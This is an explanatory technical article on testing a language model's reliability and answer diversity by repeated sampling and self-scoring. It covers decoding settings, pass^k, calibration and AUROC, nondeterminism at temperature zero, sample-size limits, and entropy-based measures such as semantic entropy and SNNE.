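# Repeated sampling and self-scoring as tests of a language model's diversity and reliability

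## What repeated answers can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a response. Two responses to the same prompt will often differ. In repeated sampling, someone gives the model one prompt several times, each time in a fresh conversation, and compares the responses. In self-scoring, the model also rates its own answers. Neither method needs access to the model's inner workings, so both work on an ordinary chat system. People use them either to judge whether an answer is likely to be true or to find out how wide a range of answers the model will give.

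### One answer is one draw

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its d tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

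p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_d | y₁, …, y_{d−1}, x)

For any prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model in the same way. The response on the screen is one sample from that distribution. A single sample reveals very little about the rest of the distribution, because an answer the model would give 95% of the time looks exactly like one it would give 15% of the time.

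Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. Close to zero, the most likely token is drawn almost every time. Lowering the temperature thus makes the samples agree more without adding to the information in the model, and agreement figures from different temperatures are not comparable. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied, and one at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer.

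Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical responses. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times at temperature zero and still saw outcomes vary, which they attributed to causes such as arithmetic rounding and server load. They could not set the temperature for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

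Training shapes the distribution in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model whose probabilities are pushed towards the frequencies in that text. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses. Next comes preference optimization, which trains the model on judgments of which of two responses is better, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a simpler method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. Because post-training has aims other than matching the text, it can move the model's probabilities far from the text's frequencies.

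### The basic test

The tester asks the model the same question ten times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right or, for a joke or story, how good it is. The tester then looks at how much the answers and the scores each vary.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used repeated sampling on a large scale. It used 31 simple prompts, such as "Name a color" and "Name a cheese", each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1.0 with a request for a one-word reply. For factual questions, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the usual reasoning that if a model repeatedly produces similar answers, its answer is more likely to be reliable. This claim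 is only about likelihood, and it depends on what "reliable" means.

### Three meanings of reliability

People call a model reliable if it gives the same answer each time, if it gives the right answer each time, or sometimes if it signals when an answer is wrong. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

The first is consistency, which does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Rabanser and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, they score its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0. The researchers designed the measure this way to keep consistency separate from accuracy.

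A model's average score can stay steady even when many of its individual answers change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested two openly available models, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice medical questions, shuffling the order of the options. Both models scored about 35%, and their scores hardly changed from one ordering to the next. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its choice at least once on about 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. These are old, small models, and reordering the options is different from asking the identical question again.

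Two measures with similar names are based on a model's successes over repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that handle customer-service requests, where a customer gets one try, so another that might have worked is no help. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a test can identify an attempt that works.

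If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time and its tries are independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries (pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸). Its chance of succeeding on all eight is about 43% (pass^8 = 0.9⁸).

This calculation holds for one task, or for many that are all equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too, because all its failures are on the same task. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also notes that real runs often depart from the independent case. The drop from pass@k to pass^k remains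 large for newer systems. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

Small samples make these figures rough. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n tries with c successes by dividing the number of ways to pick k of the c successes by the number of ways to pick k of the n tries. With nine successes in ten tries, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k gives underestimates on average.

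The third meaning, signalling errors, concerns the model's scores, which can be good in two ways. They can be calibrated, meaning that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers scored at 80 should be right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones, which is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

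Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have scores of 95, 90 and 70, and its two wrong answers have scores of 80 and 40. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 70 and 80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and is right seven times in ten, has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. Its user knows that three answers in ten are wrong but can't tell which. Another model might give its right answers 99% and its wrong ones 97%. These scores separate the answers perfectly, but anyone who took the 97% at face value would be badly misled. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released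 between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that the newer ones were noticeably better calibrated. Newer models were also better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of general research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did this worse than older ones.

### Four sets of ten answers

The following four cases are made up, though each has a real counterpart. The agreement rate is the share of the ten samples that give the most common answer.

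| Prompt | The ten answers | Agreement rate | How many are right or good |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is Einstein's birthday? | 14 March, ten times | 100% | 10 |
| Which planet is the hottest? | Mercury, ten times | 100% | 0 (it is Venus) |
| When is the birthday of a little-known academic? | Four dates, split 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | At most 4 |
| Tell me a joke. | The same joke, ten times | 100% | 10, but only one joke |

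Repeated sampling is most useful for obscure dates. A single answer would look as definite as the one for Einstein's birthday, and only repetition shows that the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the first author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three tries gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A birthday cannot be worked out from other facts, so a model that has rarely seen it in training has no pattern to fall back on. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning to set a rough lower bound on errors. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

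Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. Their metric, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. They say it does not help with errors that a model has learned from common misconceptions and repeats every time.

Naming Mercury as the hottest planet is an error of that sort. Many people assume this because Mercury is closest to the Sun, and a model that has picked up the assumption may repeat it without variation. The answers in the second row of the table are as consistent as those in the first, and the scores may not distinguish them either if the model gives both 95. Ganesh and colleagues found that errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular myths, mostly stayed the same when they varied the prompt, while errors on the medical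 questions were far more often random. Ten matching answers are therefore stronger evidence of correctness in some subjects than in others, and telling the wrong answer about Mercury from the right one about Einstein requires a source outside the model.

In the joke example, each answer is fine on its own, but the answers as a set are too similar. Someone who asks only once will never notice this problem, called mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few typical responses when many others would be equally good.

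### One right answer or many good ones

Whether agreement between samples is desirable depends first on how many good answers the prompt allows. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so if samples give different answers, some of them are wrong. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and a model that always names the same one is accurate but not diverse.

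*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) defines validity and diversity as separate quantities. Validity is the share of the model's probability that falls on valid responses. Diversity is roughly how much of the valid set the model actually covers, ignoring invalid responses. The ten Mercuries suggest a validity near zero, while the ten jokes suggest a validity near one and hardly any diversity. An agreement rate of 100% fits both cases because it mixes the two quantities.

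Prompts with many good answers are common. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), people rated how many reasonable answers various open-ended queries had. About 35% of the ratings were "more than 20", and only 19% were "fewer than 3". Responses from 42 models were only slightly less similar for queries that at least one person had rated "more than 20", with an average sentence similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a narrow range of responses from ten models to questions with many valid answers, explanations or examples.

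Many prompts call for answers that agree in some respects and vary in others. In the scheme of Jain and colleagues, ten solutions to a maths problem should reach the same number but may usefully differ in method. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about doses and drug interactions should be the same in every sample, but the range of treatments should be wide. A single figure for the spread of ten such answers would be close to meaningless, so one has to extract the doses and treatments from each answer and compare them separately.

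## Drawing the samples

Ten answers can misrepresent a model's distribution if the tester draws them in the wrong way or if ten is too few. The choices below are in roughly the order a tester has to make them.

### Separate calls or one list

A tester can call the model ten times with the same prompt, or ask for ten answers in one call, which is known as list prompting. Only the separate calls give independent samples. In each separate call, the model draws its answer from p(y | x), just as it would for a user who asked once. In a list, the model draws the second answer from p(y₂ | y₁, x′), where x′ is the prompt asking for ten answers, because the first answer is already in its context.

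Suppose a model is asked to list ten answers to the question of when a little-known academic was born. The dates might all differ, because a request for ten answers seems to call for ten different ones, or they might all match, because the model copied the first. Either way, their agreement rate is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty, because it does not estimate how often the model would give each date if asked for only one. List prompting can still be a good way to get variety.

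Separate calls can also fail to be independent. Some chat products carry memories from one conversation to the next, and some applications store replies and reuse them when a request is repeated. The tester should switch both features off. A single request can yield independent samples if the interface has a setting, usually named n, for the number of responses, because each response then starts from the prompt alone.

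### Temperature and top-p

Besides temperature, the usual decoding setting is top-p. The software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to total 100%. With three tokens at 60%, 30% and 10%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third and leaves the others at 67% and 33%. An answer that begins with the third token will then never appear, however many samples are drawn. Top-k is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens.

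Many recent commercial models no longer accept these settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and Haiku 5.5 can do the same. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. The reference pages for Anthropic's programming library state more broadly that no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6 supports top-p or top-k.

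Developers have worked out on OpenAI's forum which sampling settings its models accept, but a new release can make their findings out of date. A table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that reasoning models generally don't accept any, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none". In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried to set gpt-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error message stating that only the default of 1 was available. Moonshot's developer documentation for its Kimi models lists temperature, top-p and n (the number of responses per request) as fixed for a model with a thinking mode, but allows an n of up to five for others.

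When a service fixes the settings, the samples still show what its users will get, but the tester cannot compare two models at the same temperature or check whether a narrow set of answers would widen at a higher one. The tester should record the model version, the reasoning effort and any other settings, because changing any of them can change the spread of answers.

A reasoning model adds another source of variation. It draws a chain of reasoning r first and then an answer a that depends on it, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that could lead to it:

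p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(a | r, x)

Once a model has written a chain of reasoning, its answer may be almost fixed, even if another chain would have led to a different answer. To capture this variation, each sample has to include a new chain of reasoning, not just a restated conclusion from the same chain.

### What to vary

Repeating the same prompt varies only the random draw. A tester can also reword the question or, in a multiple-choice test, reorder the options. The two methods can give very different results, because a model may give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another.

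Ganesh and colleagues call such changes prompt multiplicity when the model's overall accuracy stays about the same. In their experiments on 16 openly available models, they computed the probability each model assigned to each option, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. This involved no random draws, so repeating the test with the same prompt would have produced the same answers every time.

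Rewording the prompts reduced that agreement. On Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the researchers tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten automatic paraphrases of each prompt. Its accuracy stayed close to 48%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, but its choice changed at least once on 42% of the questions. The researchers did not check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, so some of these changes may be reasonable responses to a different question. On TruthfulQA, they shuffled only the six worked examples before the question, and the model still changed its choice on 17% of the questions.

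The share of questions with at least one changed answer depends heavily on how many versions the tester tries. If 5% of all possible versions would change an answer, 10 versions have a 40% chance of exposing the change and 50 have a 92% chance. Ganesh and colleagues used 10 versions for Wiki-FACTOR, 20 for the medical questions and 50 for TruthfulQA, so the shares they report are not a fair comparison between benchmarks. Their other measure, the chance that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer, avoids this problem. They treat a question as stable if that chance is at least 80%. If a model gives only two different answers to a question, it must give one of them for at least about 89% of the versions for the question to count as stable.

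Whether to vary the prompt's wording depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that will always use the same prompt mainly needs repeated draws under that prompt, but testing whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded requires several wordings. If a model answers "1912" in every draw under one wording and "1913" in every draw under another, twenty draws under the first wording show 100% agreement, while ten under each show 50%. Five wordings with four draws each would reveal more about the model's sensitivity to wording than two wordings with ten draws each.

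A person should check that the paraphrases mean the same thing. In multiple-choice tests, the tester should compare the text of the chosen options rather than their letters, because an option's letter can change when the options are reordered. If the system searches for documents before answering, it also helps to record what it found. Ganesh and colleagues saw different paraphrases lead to different documents, which made the answers less consistent.

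### Why answers vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the remaining variation comes from how computers add numbers. They store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first, then adding 0.1, gives 0.1.

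A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind someone's answer. A common explanation for these rounding differences is that a graphics processor runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this as the cause for language models, because their calculations normally give identical results if the server processes exactly the same set of requests again.

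The change is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal probabilities, it can reverse their order, and the text may differ from that point on. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. The responses first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

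Queens is part of New York City, so the first split was not a factual disagreement, yet an exact comparison of the full texts would give an agreement rate of only 7.8%. Differences can matter more in reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early on can lead these models to different chains of reasoning and affect their accuracy. It also found that the number and version of the graphics processors changed the responses.

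Repeating a question at temperature 0 is therefore a poor substitute for repeated sampling. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, but it does not produce answers in proportion to their probabilities. An answer with a 30% chance at temperature 1 might never appear at temperature 0, however often the tester asks.

People who run a model on their own machines can remove the variation. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. That version also lets a tester give each request a seed, a number that fixes the random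 draws, and so reproduce a varied set of samples at a temperature above 0. Each of the ten samples needs a different seed, or the answers will be identical.

### How many samples

If an answer has probability q, the chance that it never appears in n independent samples is (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten samples miss an answer with 10% probability about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

| Probability of the answer | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 | Missed by 50 |
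|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | Almost never |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

A tester needs 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer at least once if the answer's probability is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. Ten samples are enough to show that a model is guessing freely, but not to rule out an occasional bad answer.

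The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of disagreement when ten answers are identical. If a new sample has probability d of giving a different answer, the probability of ten matching samples is (1 − d)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when d is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%. The limit falls to about 10% with thirty identical answers and 3% with a hundred.

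Estimates based on partial agreement are just as uncertain. If eight samples out of ten give a particular answer, the exact 95% interval for that answer's probability runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. The measured agreement rate also tends to be too high in small samples, because the tester picks the most common answer after seeing the results. If a model chooses evenly between two answers, its true agreement rate is 50%, but the rate measured from ten samples averages 62%.

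Cost is the main reason for stopping at about ten samples. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, studied systems that sample a small model several times and pass the question to a large model if the answers disagree. Such a system draws k small-model samples for every question and passes on a share r of the questions. This is cheaper than using the large model for everything only if a call to the large model costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much as a call to the small one. With ten samples and 30% of questions passed on, the large model must cost more than 14 times as much per call.

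### Estimating what the samples missed

Unseen answers also distort estimates of entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same and rises as probability spreads over more of them. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, treats the observed shares as the true probabilities. It is too low on average because it gives every unseen answer a probability of zero.

Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, which is an entropy of one bit. Two samples will match half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and differ half the time, giving one bit, so the average estimate is half a bit. Ten samples can never give an estimate above 3.3 bits, however many answers are possible. A model with 100 equally likely answers has 6.6 bits and a model with eight has 3 bits, so ten samples would make the two look much closer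 than they are. Comparisons between models should at least use the same number of samples for each.

One way to correct for this starts by estimating the missing mass, the total probability of all the answers that have not appeared. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples, n. A sample's answer is absent from the other n − 1 samples only if it occurred once, so the share of such samples estimates how often another draw would produce a new answer. Strictly, this is the estimate for n − 1 samples, so it is slightly off for n.

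The ten samples of the academic's birthday split 4, 3, 2 and 1 over four dates. Only one date occurred once, so the estimate is that unseen dates hold 10% of the probability. The estimate would be 100% if all ten dates had been different, and zero if they had all matched, even though the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 26%.

These extremes cause trouble for an older method, the Chao-Shen estimator, which uses Good-Turing to correct entropy. Its formula breaks down when every answer occurs once, and it leaves the observed shares unchanged when none does. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, propose a different estimate of the missing mass for small samples. They use the fact that an answer of probability p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of going unseen. For a trial value m of the missing mass, they scale down the observed shares p̂ so that they add up to 1 − m, and divide m equally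 among an estimated number v of unseen answers. They then look for the value of m that agrees with the missing mass these probabilities would be expected to produce:

m = Σ (1 − m)p̂ × [1 − (1 − m)p̂]ⁿ + m × (1 − m/v)ⁿ

For the birthday example, the solution is about 11% with one unseen date and about 15% with two. The result depends on v, which the method must estimate from the samples.

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions with between 2 and 50 possible answers, drawing ten samples at a time. When there were more possible answers than samples, SENECA had the lowest average error of the methods they compared for all eight types of distribution. With fewer possible answers, it came first or second in all but one case. The gain was smaller when they used entropy to detect wrong answers from language models. A variant of SENECA had the third-highest overall AUROC among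 the methods tested, and one of the two methods that beat it was also based on entropy. The correction doesn't help when all ten answers match, because the equation then gives m = 0 and the estimated entropy is still zero.

### Counting questions, not responses

The error bars on a test's average score depend on how many questions it covers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 70% of the 1,000 responses right. Treating the responses as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2.8 percentage points either side. That is too narrow, because ten responses to the same question share its difficulty. If the model always gets the same 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong, the nine extra samples per question add no information about its accuracy on questions of this kind. The correct interval is then the one for 100 independent results, about 9 points either side.

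Most cases fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two responses to the same question, Q questions with n samples each are worth this many independent responses:

Q × n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 responses give an estimate about as precise as 182 independent responses would, and the interval is plus or minus 6.7 points. The tester can calculate the interval without knowing ρ by working out the share of correct responses for each question and treating those 100 shares as the data. The standard error of the average is then the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of 100. The same method works for agreement rates. To compare two models on the same questions, the tester takes the difference between their scores on each question and calculates the standard error of the average difference.

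For a fixed budget, adding questions usually improves an estimate of average accuracy more than drawing more samples per question, although measuring spread requires at least two samples per question. That changes if the test already includes every question of interest, such as the 50 questions that a company's help page has to answer, because the only uncertainty left comes from the random draws within each question.

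## Measuring how much the answers differ

Any measure of spread needs a rule for when two answers are the same, or for how similar they are. Suppose we ask a model ten times in which city a little-known composer was born.

- Vienna: "Vienna" (three times), "In Vienna", "Vienna, Austria" and "He was born in Vienna"
- Prague: "Prague" (twice) and "It was Prague"
- Brno: "Brno" (once)

An exact comparison of the texts finds seven different answers. Grouping them by meaning leaves three semantic clusters, of 6, 3 and 1.

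### From clusters to a number

The agreement rate is 60%. It depends only on the size of the largest cluster, so a split of 6-1-1-1-1 would have the same rate. There are three distinct answers, as there would be in an 8-1-1 split.

Entropy takes every cluster's share into account. If p_c is the share of cluster c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

For the composer, this comes to 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (1.30 bits). A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which occurs when all ten answers are different.

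Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by ln n, where n is the number of samples, to make results from different sample sizes comparable. The composer's score is then 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. But dividing by ln n can mislead when the model's answers come from a small fixed set. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, which is 30% of the maximum for ten samples but only 15% of the maximum for a hundred.

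Collision probability, the chance that two independent samples give the same answer, is easier to interpret. It equals the sum of the squared shares, here 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. This plug-in estimate is too high on average because it includes each answer's match with itself. The unbiased version uses only pairs of different samples. Ten samples form 45 pairs, of which 15 match on Vienna and 3 on Prague, so the estimate is 18/45, or 0.40. With n_c samples in cluster c, the general formula is

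Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The effective number of answers is the inverse of the collision probability. It is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. For the composer, the plug-in estimate gives about 2.2 and the unbiased estimate about 2.5. If no two samples match, the unbiased collision estimate is zero and the effective number is infinite, so the tester needs more samples.

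Common answers dominate the collision probability. An answer with a 5% share adds only 0.0025 to the sum, so Shannon entropy is better if rare answers matter. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) uses the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln Σ p_c², which is the logarithm of the effective number and contains the same information.

### The semantic entropy algorithm

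Sorting answers by hand is easy for ten short answers but hard for thousands. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) automated the sorting and introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution of samples over clusters of answers with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues later refined the method, which has four steps.

1. **Draw the samples.** Farquhar and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence each time. For their ten samples at temperature 1, they set top-p to 0.9 and top-k to 50.
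2. **Test pairs for mutual entailment.** One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers mean the same if each entails the other. The test includes the question, because "Paris" alone makes no claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.
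3. **Form the clusters.** The first answer starts a cluster. The software compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster and adds it to the first cluster that matches. If none does, the answer starts a new cluster.
4. **Calculate the entropy of the cluster shares.**

Comparing each answer with only one member of each cluster saves computation. If the composer's first three samples are Vienna, Prague and Brno, in that order, the software needs 12 comparisons instead of 45. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's outputs don't always follow this rule, so the order of the samples can affect the clusters.

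### Token probabilities or counts

One version of semantic entropy uses the probabilities the model gave to the sampled texts, and the other only counts samples. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the first with a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94 nats. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so their probabilities add up to 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

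In practice, the software adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to one. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by at most one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a text's average log-probability per token instead of its total log-probability, though they note that this has little theoretical justification.

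Entropy figures from the two papers may not be comparable. Farquhar and colleagues weight each cluster by its probability, while the formula given by Kuhn and colleagues averages −ln p over the clusters with equal weights. Applied literally to the Paris example, that formula would give 1.20 nats instead of 0.33.

The count-only version, also called discrete semantic entropy, uses each cluster's share of the samples, as in the 6-3-1 calculation. It works with any chat service. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were unavailable at the time, and found that the two versions detected errors about equally well.

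Like any plug-in entropy estimate, the count-only version is biased downward when there are few samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on five small open models. They didn't know the true entropy, so they used the token-probability version with 100 samples as the reference. At typical sample sizes, the count-only estimate was too low on average.

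For the composer, the Chao-Shen correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues modified this correction by combining the Good-Turing estimate with the entailment probabilities to estimate the number of clusters, including unseen ones. On biomedical questions with ten samples, their version had less than half the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate for all five models.

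### Variety of wording is not variety of content

Some measures compare the words directly, without clustering the answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the texts. One minus the average ROUGE-L over all pairs measures spread. Another common measure, distinct n-grams, is the number of different n-word sequences in all the samples divided by the total number of such sequences. Both measures take little compute and need no second model.

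They can rank answers in the wrong order, as these three sentences show:

- A: "Paris is the capital of France."
- B: "The capital of France is Paris."
- C: "The capital of France is Lyon."

A and B mean the same, but their longest shared sequence is four words out of six, a ROUGE-L of 0.67. B and C contradict each other but score higher, at 0.83. Counting distinct two-word sequences has the same problem. A and B have seven distinct sequences out of ten, and B and C have six, so the paraphrases look more diverse than the contradiction. Length also affects this count, because common phrases recur more often in longer texts.

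*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which look different but are the same answer. It also shows a model answering an opinion question in many phrasings while always taking the same position. A word-based measure would wrongly count those phrasings as different opinions.

Word overlap is still useful when the wording itself matters, as when ten stories all open with the same sentence. It can also be a rough guide to meaning in long texts. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that average word overlap was the second-best method for summaries and translations among those that use only the answers' text. It did much worse than the other methods on question answering.

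### Embeddings and graded similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical. Wang and Zhang describe a measure of spread equal to one minus the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of samples.

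This measure is closely related to collision probability. If every pair within a cluster had a similarity of 1 and every other pair had 0, the composer's mean similarity would be 18/45, or 0.40, and the spread would be 0.60. Real embeddings give different cities some similarity, because every answer names a city in reply to the same question. If pairs from different clusters had a similarity of 0.7, the spread would fall to 0.18 with the same ten answers. The scale therefore depends on the embedding model, so the sentence similarities in *Artificial Hivemind*, for example, can be compared with each other but not with results from another embedding model.

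Semantic entropy has the opposite weakness. Two answers are either in the same cluster or not, so a slight difference in meaning can count as much as a complete contradiction. This matters more for longer answers, which have more details that can differ. On SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of clusters. If ten answers fall into ten separate clusters, the count-only entropy is 2.30 nats, however similar the answers are.

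Their alternative, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), uses a similarity score f for every pair of answers and a scaling constant τ:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

The inner sum is large when answer aᵢ has close neighbours among the samples, and the closest ones contribute most. The score f can be ROUGE-L, an entailment probability or cosine similarity. Count-only semantic entropy is a special case where the exponential term is 1/n for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is then 0.6 for each Vienna answer, 0.3 for each Prague answer and 0.1 for Brno, and the entropy is again 0.90.

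With graded scores, SNNE has no natural zero. If f is 1 for identical answers and τ is 1, ten identical answers score −3.30. SNNE is therefore useful for ranking questions by how much their answers differ, but a single value means little on its own.

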